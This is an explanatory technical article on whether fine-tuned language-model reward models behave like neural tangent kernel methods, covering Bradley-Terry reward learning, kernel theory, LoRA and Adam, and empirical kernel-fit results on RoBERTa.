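# Fine-tuned reward models as kernel methods: the neural tangent kernel view and its guarantees

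## Reward learning from comparisons, and what a kernel is

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. To train one, developers collect comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the comparisons. They then use its scores in place of human judgement when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning or pick the best of several candidate answers.

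Kernel methods are learning algorithms that predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Statisticians know a great deal about what these methods can learn and how large their errors can be. Some theorists argue that a fine-tuned network behaves like a kernel method whose similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, is computed from the network's gradients. If that holds for reward models, guarantees from kernel theory apply to them too.

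Such guarantees are hard to get by other means because reward models are large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range from 350 million parameters for a small model to 70 billion for a large one. The classical approach bounds the error by the size of the reward class, the set of reward functions a learning method may choose from. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved a bound of this kind in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. In their bound, the gap between a network's likelihood on its training comparisons and its likelihood on new ones grows roughly as the square root of (depth × parameters / number of comparisons). Their theorem covers plain feed-forward networks, and they do not apply it to language models. With 350 million parameters and a million comparisons, the square root of the ratio of parameters to comparisons is about 19,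 before accounting for depth. A model that assigns equal probability to both responses in every pair has an average loss of only 0.69, so the bound is uninformative at this scale unless the theorem's unspecified constant is tiny.

Assuming that the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs does not make the bound useful. In the same paper, the squared error shrinks with the number of comparisons N as N^(−β/(d+2β)), where d is the number of input coordinates and β measures smoothness. For d = 1,024, a plausible width for a language model's internal vectors, and β = 2, a million comparisons reduce that factor by less than 3 per cent. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, which used d = 10, choices based on the learned reward improved as networks grew, then worsened past a near-optimal size, though a broad range of architectures did almost equally well. A useful guarantee needs a reward class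 limited to functions that fine-tuning can plausibly reach.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Comparisons yield scores only under some assumption about how preference depends on reward. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r gives the form in use today:

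P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the difference inside it is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a margin of 1 gives 73 per cent, and 3 gives 95 per cent.

Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood: they look for the function that makes the observed choices most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, this amounts to minimising the average over all n comparisons of

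−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The gradient of the loss weights each comparison by σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)). This weight is one half when the two scores are equal, close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, and close to 0 when it scores the chosen response far above the rejected one.

The loss depends only on margins. Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so that quantity can't be identified from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

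Using the sigmoid also means making assumptions about annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the older Thurstone model, which has a slightly different curve.

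They also point to a difficulty that matters more for what follows. Statisticians designed the Bradley-Terry model for contests in which each player plays many times. This is true of a public chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, where each model has over 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with only one other, once. N responses then give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N, so there is too little data to score each response separately, let alone one that no annotator has seen. The score has to be computed from features of the response, so that comparisons of one response also help estimate the scores of similar ones. If the score is linear in the features, the problem becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, which statisticians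 were using by 1973.

### Three ways to get a reward from a language model

A language model turns a text into a hidden vector h, and its output layer turns h into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). There are three common ways to get a reward from such a model.

A scalar-head reward model replaces the output layer with a new layer that gives one number, r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, where h(x, y) is the hidden vector at the end of the response and u is a new weight vector. The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of coordinate-by-coordinate products. Lambert describes this reward model design as the most common.

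The second way to get a score is to keep the output layer and ask the model a question. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) appended "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and its solution, trained the model to continue with the right word, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. They trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, not on comparisons. A raw probability suits the Bradley-Terry model poorly because it lies between 0 and 1, so the margin between two scores cannot exceed 1 and the predicted preference cannot exceed about 73 per cent. The log-odds, log P(Yes) − log P(No), have no such limit. The output layer's normalising constant cancels, which leaves ⟨u(Yes) − u(No), h⟩, where u(Yes) and u(No) are the rows of the pretrained output layer for the two words. This is again a scalar head, but its weights come from pretraining and already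 distinguish "Yes" from "No". Fine-tuning that poses the task as filling in a word is called prompt-based fine-tuning, and the best-known kernel results for language models concern this set-up.

The third way needs neither a new layer nor a question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on a reward model: maximise reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model. The best policy for that goal has a closed form. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving for r gives

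r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] + a term that depends on x alone,

where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference. The last term cancels in every comparison. What remains, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward, and direct preference optimization (DPO) fits it with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a shift that depends on the prompt. On paper its reward class has no limits at all. Whatever limits it in practice comes from training.

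Two of these designs, scalar-head and implicit reward models, can behave very differently when trained on the same data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same four small language models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. The scalar-head models were 100 per cent accurate on both the original wordings and paraphrases. The implicit reward models were also perfect on the original wordings, but fell to about 2 per cent on paraphrases, far worse than guessing. The test was deliberately artificial, with eight hand-written responses. On realistic data, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards still did worse on paraphrased and translated responses, but they matched or beat scalar heads when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics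 or code.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. Suppose that the hidden vectors stay fixed and only the scalar head learns. One gradient step of size η on the comparison (x, y⁺, y⁻) then changes the reward of any other pair (x′, y′) by

η · σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

The first two factors are the same for every (x′, y′), so differences in how the update affects responses depend only on the inner product. A response's reward rises if its hidden vector has a larger inner product with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. For the implicit reward, the corresponding expression multiplies such inner products, token by token, by coefficients that depend on whether the tokens match. These coefficients can be negative, so training on one wording can lower the reward of a paraphrase. The same pretrained model therefore gives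 different measures of similarity depending on how the reward is computed from it.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a function k(a, b) = ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩ that returns the inner product of the features φ of two inputs. In reward modelling, an input is a prompt and a response. For a scalar head on fixed hidden vectors, φ is the hidden vector h. A kernel method needs only the values of k, so for n data points it uses an n-by-n matrix K, however many coordinates φ has.

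Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). When φ has finitely many coordinates, these are the functions f(a) = ⟨w, φ(a)⟩ for some weight vector w, and the RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f. (With infinitely many coordinates the definition needs limits, but the picture is the same.) The norm measures complexity in a specific sense. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

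|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖,

so a function with a small norm cannot give very different values to inputs with similar features. All functions with norm at most B form a ball, and such a ball can serve as a reward class. Its definition makes no mention of the number of parameters.

A search through this space sounds infinite, and the representer theorem makes it finite. Take any loss that depends on f only through its values at n data points z₁, …, zₙ, and add a penalty λ‖f‖². The minimiser then has the form

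f(a) = α₁k(z₁, a) + … + αₙk(zₙ, a).

Any part of w perpendicular to all the training features makes w longer without changing the values at the data, so the best w has no such part. With comparisons as data, each term becomes a difference, k((x, y⁺), ·) − k((x, y⁻), ·), and only one weight per comparison is needed.

For the squared loss the weights follow from a linear system, α = (K + λI)⁻¹t, where t lists the target values and I is the identity matrix. This is kernel regression. Take three responses to one prompt, with features A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself, A and B have a kernel value of 0.8 with each other, and C has 0 with both. Here are two possible sets of target rewards:

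| Targets for A, B, C | Weights α for an exact fit (λ = 0) | Norm | Fitted rewards at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.56, 0.56, −1 | 1.45 | 0.90, 0.90, −0.83 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 5, −5, −1 | 3.32 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.83 |

The targets have the same size in both rows, but the second row assigns opposite rewards to two responses that are nearly identical under the kernel, which more than doubles the norm. This also makes the pattern harder to learn. The same mild penalty reduces the fit on A and B by a tenth in the first row and by half in the second. A ball of radius 2 contains the first reward function and excludes the second. By the inequality above, no function in that ball can give A and B rewards that differ by more than 1.26, so under the Bradley-Terry model the predicted probability that people choose A over B cannot exceed 78 per cent. If people in fact choose A 90 per cent of the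 time, no reward function in the ball can match that rate, however much data is collected.

### The argument in four premises

Kernel theory offers two kinds of guarantee for such a ball. A confidence set is a set of rewards, built from the data, that contains the true reward with a stated probability; it shows how much the comparisons have left open. Regret is the total reward lost over many rounds by not always choosing the best response, and a regret bound limits how costly it is to learn while acting. (Luo and colleagues use the word differently, for the average loss of one final decision rule.)

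Carrying these guarantees over to a fine-tuned reward model takes four premises.

1. Fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel. The network that comes out of training makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method whose kernel one could have computed from the pretrained weights.
2. Preference training does so too, with the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the classification losses behind most of the evidence.
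3. The true reward lies in a ball of that kernel's RKHS. More exactly, its difference from the pretrained model's reward has a norm of at most some known B.
4. The ball is small enough for the resulting confidence sets and regret bounds to be informative.

The first two premises hold by construction if developers freeze the language model and train only a scalar head. The reward is then linear in fixed features, and the method is a kernel method with k = ⟨h, h′⟩. Razin and colleagues note that such reward models have been competitive. Most developers, however, train all the weights, which changes h. Razin and colleagues also trained all the weights in their experiments, and the predictions they had derived for fixed hidden vectors were still correct in direction. This supports the first two premises only mildly, because a prediction about which design does better can hold even when the features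 change a lot, while a confidence set requires numerical accuracy.

The third premise is about human preferences, so agreement between a network and its kernel is not evidence for it. It also trades off against the fourth premise, because a larger B makes the ball more likely to contain the true reward but widens the confidence set and loosens the regret bound. We can't tell from the comparisons alone how large B needs to be.

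## When fine-tuning counts as kernel regression

The first premise, that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel, concerns a kernel built from the network's gradients at the pretrained weights. Write f(a; θ) for the network's output on input a with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the pretrained parameters. The gradient ∇f(a; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) uses this gradient as the feature vector of a:

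k(a, b) = ⟨∇f(a; θ₀), ∇f(b; θ₀)⟩.

Two inputs have a large kernel value if a small parameter change that raises the model's output on one also raises its output on the other. The feature vector has one coordinate per parameter, which makes 125 million coordinates for RoBERTa-base, a small language model that researchers often use to test this theory.

In a scalar-head reward model, the gradient of the reward with respect to the head's weights is the hidden vector h. The eNTK is therefore ⟨h, h′⟩, which is the kernel when the language model is frozen, plus a term for each additional trained layer.

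### From one training step to kernel regression

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) defines kernel behaviour by two conditions. The first, linearization, is that each training step changes the output by almost exactly the amount calculated from the gradient. The second, fixed features, is that the gradients stay close to their values at the pretrained weights.

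Suppose that training uses one labelled example a_t at step t. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss ℓ is χ_t ∇f(a_t), where χ = ∂ℓ/∂f is the output derivative, the slope of the loss in the network's output. For two-way classification with the logistic loss, its size equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it shows how far the output still has to move. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηχ_t ∇f(a_t; θ_{t−1}). For any other input a,

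f(a; θ_t) − f(a; θ_{t−1})
≈ ⟨∇f(a; θ_{t−1}), θ_t − θ_{t−1}⟩ (by linearization)
= −ηχ_t ⟨∇f(a; θ_{t−1}), ∇f(a_t; θ_{t−1})⟩ (by the update rule)
≈ −ηχ_t k(a, a_t) (by fixed features).

Adding up T steps gives

f(a; θ_T) ≈ f(a; θ₀) − η[χ₁k(a, a₁) + … + χ_T k(a, a_T)].

In the kernel regime, the fine-tuned model's output is the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of kernel functions at the training inputs, which is the form the representer theorem gives. If training uses the squared loss and takes enough small steps, these weights approach those of unpenalized kernel regression fitted to the targets minus the pretrained outputs.

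Stopping gradient descent earlier works much like a penalty. If a pattern in the training targets is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue μ, kernel regression with penalty λ fits a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of it. Gradient descent on half the squared error fits a fraction 1 − e^(−μt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the pattern of equal rewards for A and B has eigenvalue 1.8, and the pattern of opposite rewards has eigenvalue 0.2. Kernel regression with a penalty of 0.2 fitted 90 per cent of the first pattern and 50 per cent of the second. Gradient descent for a time of t = 1/0.2 = 5 fits over 99.9 per cent of the first and 63 per cent of the second. Both methods fit more of the pattern that gives similar responses similar rewards.

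Both conditions hold only approximately, as a network with two parameters shows. Let f = w·u with w = u = 1, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the kernel value is 2. Take one gradient step with learning rate η = 0.5. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is χ = 0.5, both parameters fall to 0.75 and the output falls from 1 to 0.5625. The kernel predicts an output of 0.5, which overstates the change by an eighth of the predicted amount, and the kernel value drops to 1.125. If χ = 0.05, the kernel overstates the change by only an eightieth of the predicted amount, and the kernel value drops only to 1.90.

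### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate three different claims: that the eNTK can solve a task, that training follows the eNTK, and that the network is infinitely wide.

The eNTK solves a task if kernel regression with its features is about as accurate as fine-tuning. This does not show how the fine-tuned network reached its own solution. Malladi and colleagues found a news-classification task that the eNTK solves even though fine-tuning with the usual optimizer does not follow the kernel, probably because the most accurate runs used a large learning rate. But if fine-tuning does follow the kernel and ends up accurate, kernel regression must be accurate too. So if kernel regression fails on a task where fine-tuning succeeds, fine-tuning did not follow the kernel on that task.

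A developer could also skip fine-tuning and use kernel regression on the eNTK as the reward model. Kernel guarantees would then apply without the assumption, required for ordinary fine-tuning, that the network's training follows the kernel.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018, proved that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights. Their theorem does not cover fine-tuning, because pretrained weights are not random. Infinite width alone does not keep the kernel constant, because infinitely wide networks with other scalings of weights and learning rates learn features.

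### Kernel behaviour by rescaling

Nor is width necessary. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a smooth model of any width follows its kernel if one scales up its output in the right way. Applied to a pretrained network, their construction trains

F(a; θ) = f(a; θ₀) + α[f(a; θ) − f(a; θ₀)]

with a large α. The bracket is a centred output, meaning that it equals zero when training starts.

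A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose that F has to change by c. Then f itself has to change by only c/α. Let G be the length of the gradient, and let L bound how much the gradient changes per unit of movement in the parameters. The shortest move that achieves the change has a length of about c/(αG), so the gradient changes by a fraction of at most about

cL/(αG²).

Doubling α halves this fraction. The argument fails without centring, because α would also multiply the pretrained output and the parameters would have to move far to cancel it.

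Developers do not normally rescale reward models like this, so the result does not describe their practice. The ratio is still a useful guide with α = 1. It is small if the output needs to change little (small c) or if the network is close to linear in its parameters (small L/G²). The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues relies on L/G² being small. In fine-tuning, c may be small because a pretrained model can already be close to the right answer.

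### Tasks that the pretrained model has nearly solved

That is the idea behind the theorem of Malladi and colleagues. In prompt-based fine-tuning, a developer might classify film reviews by appending "It was" and a blank to each one, then comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. A model that has learned to fill in blanks can often classify reviews accurately even before fine-tuning.

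The theorem idealises this observation. It concerns a series of models that share a pretraining recipe and differ in width n, the number of coordinates in the hidden vectors. A task is natural in the infinite-width limit if, for every labelled example, the output derivative χ of the pretrained model tends to zero as n grows. An infinitely wide pretrained model would then solve the task perfectly given only the prompt. Malladi and colleagues proved that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows both linearization and fixed features in the limit. They also assumed that the output neither grows without bound nor stays frozen as n increases, and that the number of training steps does not depend on n. The result covers almost any architecture in use, including transformers.

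The proof first shows that χ stays small throughout training. Each step moves the output by an amount proportional to χ, and the slope of the loss changes at a bounded rate, so each step can raise χ only a little. After any fixed number of steps, χ is still of the same order as its largest initial value.

The rest of the proof treats a small output derivative χ as a small learning rate η, because the two appear in gradient descent only as the product ηχ. Training with χ of order n^(−d), where n is the network's width, is therefore the same as training with χ of order 1 and a learning rate n^d times smaller. Yang and Hu (2021) had already derived an exponent from how initial weights and learning rates scale with width. The exponent is zero for networks that learn features and positive for networks that follow a fixed kernel. Dividing the learning rate by n^d raises this exponent by d, so a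 network can learn features during pretraining and still follow a fixed kernel during fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a three-layer linear network, f(a) = VᵀWUa, in which only W and U are trained. One training step changes the output through W alone, through U alone and through both together. The two separate effects are proportional to χ and add up to the kernel's prediction, while the joint effect is proportional to χ². In pretraining, χ is of order 1, so the joint effect is comparable in size to the separate ones. On a natural task, the joint effect becomes negligible compared with the separate ones.

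The assumption is demanding, because exact kernel behaviour occurs only in a limit where the model needs almost no fine-tuning. It is also hard to test, because a test requires public models that differ only in width. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base (width n = 768) with RoBERTa-large (n = 1,024), which is also deeper. The average output derivative fell on four of nine tasks and rose on three. It was never below 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a model that guesses.

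A new output layer, such as the scalar head of a reward model, violates the assumption. If its weights are random, the first outputs carry no information about the labels, and χ averages about one half however wide the pretrained network is. Malladi and colleagues add that, without the assumption, a network that learned features in pretraining will keep learning them in fine-tuning if the learning rates scale with width in the same way. A reward computed as the log-odds of "Yes" and "No" keeps the pretrained output layer and could in principle satisfy the assumption. With a scalar head, it helps to train the head alone before unfreezing the other layers, because this lowers χ before the features can change. Malladi and colleagues did this in their experiments with new heads, but their theorem does not cover it.

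### Adam and the sign of the gradient

Most language model developers use Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Early in training, with a small learning rate η, the gradient hardly changes while these averages accumulate, so this quotient is close to +1 or −1. Adam therefore moves each parameter by roughly η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a simplified rule, which makes each step exactly η, was about as accurate as fine-tuning with Adam.

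The one-step derivation goes through as before, with a different update. Since the sign of a product is the product of the signs, the output on a changes by about −η · sign(χ_t) · k_s(a, a_t), where

k_s(a, b) = ⟨∇f(a; θ₀), sign ∇f(b; θ₀)⟩.

This sign-gradient kernel is not symmetric. Suppose that a has gradient (3, 1) and b has gradient (1, −1). Then k_s(a, b) = 3 − 1 = 2, but k_s(b, a) = 1 − 1 = 0, so a step on b changes the output on a, but a step on a does not change the output on b. An asymmetric function generates no RKHS, so it does not provide the norm and ball that the usual confidence sets require. Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients. It has an RKHS, but their theorem does not show that training follows it.

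Taking signs also means that a small output derivative χ no longer shrinks the steps, as it does under gradient descent. They are the same size whether χ is 0.5 or 0.005. For Adam, the theorem for natural tasks therefore also assumes that the developer scales down the learning rate from its pretraining value in proportion to the largest initial χ. Malladi and colleagues point out that the best learning rates for fine-tuning are lower than those for pretraining, but nothing ensures that they are lower by this factor.

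The simplification fails later in training. Adam's running averages make each update depend on the whole history of gradients, so an example's effect no longer separates into a weight and a fixed similarity. According to Malladi and colleagues, Littwin and Yang (2023) found that no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large. For a reward model trained with Adam, the theory covers at most an early phase, and it doesn't give the length of that phase in steps.

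### LoRA as a random projection

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which they freeze a pretrained weight matrix W and train a correction BA, where A has only k rows and B only k columns. The rank k is often as small as 8. B starts at zero and A starts with random Gaussian entries. Malladi and colleagues argue that LoRA changes the kernel very little if k is large enough, even though it removes most of the trainable parameters.

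Consider a single layer with input vector z, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product of g and z, so for two inputs the layer contributes

⟨g, g′⟩ · ⟨z, z′⟩

to the eNTK. Under LoRA, the gradient with respect to A is zero because B is zero. The gradient with respect to B is the outer product of g and Az, and the layer contributes

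⟨g, g′⟩ · ⟨Az, Az′⟩.

The only difference is that A projects z at random into k dimensions. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma states that random projections, suitably scaled, roughly preserve inner products. If the squared lengths of g and z never exceed c, the probability that any entry of the N-by-N kernel matrix changes by c²ε or more is at most

4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4).

The required rank grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, but the constants are large. With 32 examples and ε = 0.5, 95 per cent confidence requires a rank of about 360. At rank 8, which Malladi and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound exceeds 1 for every ε and so gives no guarantee, partly because it is loose. For vectors of length 1, the typical error of a rank-8 projection is between 0.35 and 0.5 in one layer, and errors in different layers partly cancel because each layer has its own random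 A. Across 24 layers that contribute equally, the typical error would be between 0.07 and 0.1.

The theorem compares LoRA with full training of the same layers. If developers apply LoRA to some layers and freeze the others, the frozen layers contribute nothing to the kernel. The theorem also assumes that full fine-tuning follows its kernel, so it extends kernel behaviour to LoRA but gives no new reason to expect it.

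### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Two papers from 2026 obtain kernel behaviour without natural tasks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss to keep the parameters close to their pretrained values. In the linearized model, this is the same kind of penalty as the one on the RKHS norm, because the difference from the pretrained output is ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(a; θ₀)⟩, and the RKHS norm of this difference is at most ‖θ − θ₀‖.

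Their theorems assume the squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps. Let R be the pretrained model's error, the length of the vector of outputs minus targets on the training data. Let G bound the gradient of all the training outputs taken together, and let L bound how fast that gradient changes, both within a radius r of θ₀. Theorem 2 limits the movement of the parameters:

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2GR · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

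The right-hand side is at most 2GR/λ. Without a penalty, it becomes 2GRt and grows throughout training. This 2GRt is the bound of Chizat and colleagues with α = 1.

Theorem 3 limits the distance between the fine-tuned network's outputs and those of a linearized model that trains alongside it:

gap ≤ 2G²R · (4LR/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

By Theorem 4, if the penalty strength λ is at least 2GR/r, the parameters stay in the region where G and L are valid, and the bound holds at all times. With a weaker penalty, the bound holds only up to a certain time.

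Even so, the bound grows without limit as training continues. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this, since the bound approaches 2G²Rt rather than zero as λ increases. This is because the proof compares the penalized network with a linearized model that has no penalty, which keeps moving towards the targets while the penalty holds the network back. Neither model's error ever exceeds R, so the gap can't exceed 2R, and the bound is uninformative once it passes 2R. That happens by t = 1/G² + 1/λ. With a strong penalty, this time is roughly 1/G², when the linearized model has fitted at most 86 per cent of even its easiest pattern.

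Theorem 2 is more useful here. Combined with Taylor's theorem, it implies that the network's outputs on the training data stay within 2L(GR/λ)² of the network's first-order expansion throughout training, provided that λ is at least 2GR/r. That expansion is the pretrained output plus a function whose RKHS norm is at most 2GR/λ. The penalty therefore keeps the learned function close to a ball of that radius, even if it does not make training reproduce unpenalised kernel regression. The radius depends on G, which is hard to bound for a large network, and a strong penalty can also prevent a good fit. The constants would change for a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of the squared loss. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues ran their experiments with cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, so the experiments fall outside the conditions of their theorems.

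### Early stopping in wide transformers

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) limits training time instead. Sun and Raskutti aim to explain why fine-tuning for only a few passes over the data, as developers often do, is enough. They consider a transformer that learns a numerical target from N noisy examples by gradient descent, with a learning rate of order 1/width. They prove that the fine-tuned network equals its first-order expansion around the pretrained weights, up to an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

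Sun and Raskutti then bound the distance between the fine-tuned network and the true target function, which is closer to what a user of a reward model wants to know. As training goes on, the error from bias, the part of the target that the network has not yet learned, falls. The errors from variance, which comes from fitting noise, and from the accumulated drift of the kernel both rise. The best time to stop is therefore somewhere in between, and at that time the mean squared error is at most of order N^(−1/2), with high probability, if the network is wide enough. If the kernel's eigenvalues decay as k^(−2β) with β above one half, they expect the faster rate N^(−2β/(2β+1)). With β = 1, a hundred times as much data would reduce the error about 22-fold. Neither exponent depends on the number of input coordinates, a dependence that made the smoothness bound of Luo and colleagues useless for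 language models.

Like the argument's third premise, the theorem assumes that the difference between the target and the pretrained function lies in the kernel's RKHS, but it doesn't specify a radius. The stopping time depends on the norm of this difference and on the noise level. Developers know neither, so in practice Sun and Raskutti stop training when the error on held-out data no longer improves.

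A second theorem gives the same rate when developers attach a new linear head with random weights and train it together with the pretrained layers. Apart from the loss, this is the set-up of a scalar-head reward model. It is also the set-up that fails the natural-task condition.

This generality depends on an assumption about pretraining. To extend results about random weights to pretrained ones, the proof assumes that the pretrained weights are within a distance of order width^(−1/2) of their random starting point. Within that distance the kernel barely changes, so pretraining must itself have been lazy. The eNTK at the pretrained weights would then be almost the same as the kernel of an untrained network, and pretraining would have improved the starting function but not the measure of similarity between texts. Malladi and colleagues reject this picture because they think gradients do change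 when developers pretrain large models in practice. If they are right, the second theorem covers a scalar head only when the language model beneath it is unlike the ones developers use.

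## How closely fine-tuned language models follow their kernel

The theorems on kernel behaviour assume limits or special conditions, such as infinite width or a strong penalty, so only measurement can show whether a real model follows its kernel. Malladi and colleagues published the first such measurements in 2023, alongside their theorem on natural tasks.

### Fourteen tasks on RoBERTa-base

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts on 14 classification tasks. In eight of them, the model classifies a single text. In SST-2, for example, it judges whether a film review is positive, and in TREC it identifies which of six types a question belongs to. In the other six, the model classifies a pair of texts. In SNLI and MNLI, it judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each task, they drew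 five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They also ran a smaller experiment with 512 examples per class and three training sets.

They fitted a kernel classifier with the eNTK on the same data. They added the pretrained model's outputs to the kernel's, and used validation data to choose the scale of those outputs and the strength of the penalty. For fine-tuning, they searched separately over learning rates and batch sizes. The scores therefore compare the best kernel classifier with the best fine-tuned network, rather than comparing a network with the kernel model that the theory predicts for its learning rate and number of steps.

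| Task | 16 per class: fine-tuned / kernel | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| TREC (question types) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 65.7 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 65.5 | 83.9 / 74.6 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |

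These scores come from plain stochastic gradient descent and the ordinary eNTK. They are accuracy percentages, except for MRPC, which is scored by F1, a measure that accounts for both missed paraphrases and false alarms. Malladi and colleagues conclude that the eNTK consistently solves 12 of the 14 tasks. On a few tasks it did slightly better than fine-tuning, perhaps because a kernel classifier can give little weight to an unusual training example.

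Even on SST-2, similar accuracy does not imply similar predictions. A network with 89.0 per cent accuracy and a kernel classifier with 88.3 per cent could disagree on up to 22.7 per cent of reviews, if they never misclassified the same one.

The gap also tends to widen with more data. Excluding TREC, where the gap shrinks from 24 points to 9, the average gap across the other 13 tasks grows from 2.3 points with 16 examples per class to 3.1 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. On MRPC it grows from half a point to 8.5. This matters for reward models, which usually train on many thousands of comparisons. Reward models also tend to go through their data only a few times, while these experiments went through each small training set between 64 and 256 times, depending on the batch size, and kept the best checkpoint.

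The results on SST-2 are just as close with Adam. Fine-tuning and the sign-gradient kernel both scored 88.3 with 16 examples per class. On TREC with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 92.6, but the asymmetric kernel that the theory prescribes for early Adam training scored 21.0, below the pretrained model's 27.4. The symmetric version scored 82.0. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetric kernel's low score comes from the unusual method needed to fit it, so the score may be weak evidence about how the network trained.

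### Thresholds set by hand

Besides comparing accuracy, Malladi and colleagues tested the two conditions for kernel behaviour directly. They counted a task as showing kernel behaviour if it met three criteria:

- The kernel classifier reaches at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned network's score.
- The linearized model, which is the pretrained model's first-order expansion evaluated at the fine-tuned parameters, recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
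- The average distance between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is below 2.0.

By the researchers' count, eight tasks consistently met these criteria. Four are sentiment tasks, and the pretrained model was already well above chance on most of those. The formal definition gives no numerical thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation, and they urge readers to look at the underlying data.

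The 90 per cent criterion is weak on hard tasks. On RTE, another entailment task, fine-tuning with 16 examples per class reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, so a kernel classifier needed only 54.0 per cent to pass. That is about one percentage point above the pretrained model's score without fine-tuning, 53.1 per cent, which was barely better than chance.

The criterion for linearization is also lenient, although some tasks pass it easily. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning with Adam raised accuracy from 79.0 to 89.3 per cent. The linearized model reached 88.6 per cent, recovering 93 per cent of the improvement. It would have passed at 84.2 per cent, about half the improvement, even though it would then have made about 50 per cent more mistakes than the fine-tuned network. On SNLI, the linearized model recovered only about a quarter of the improvement, and on MNLI with 16 examples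 per class it was less accurate than the pretrained model.

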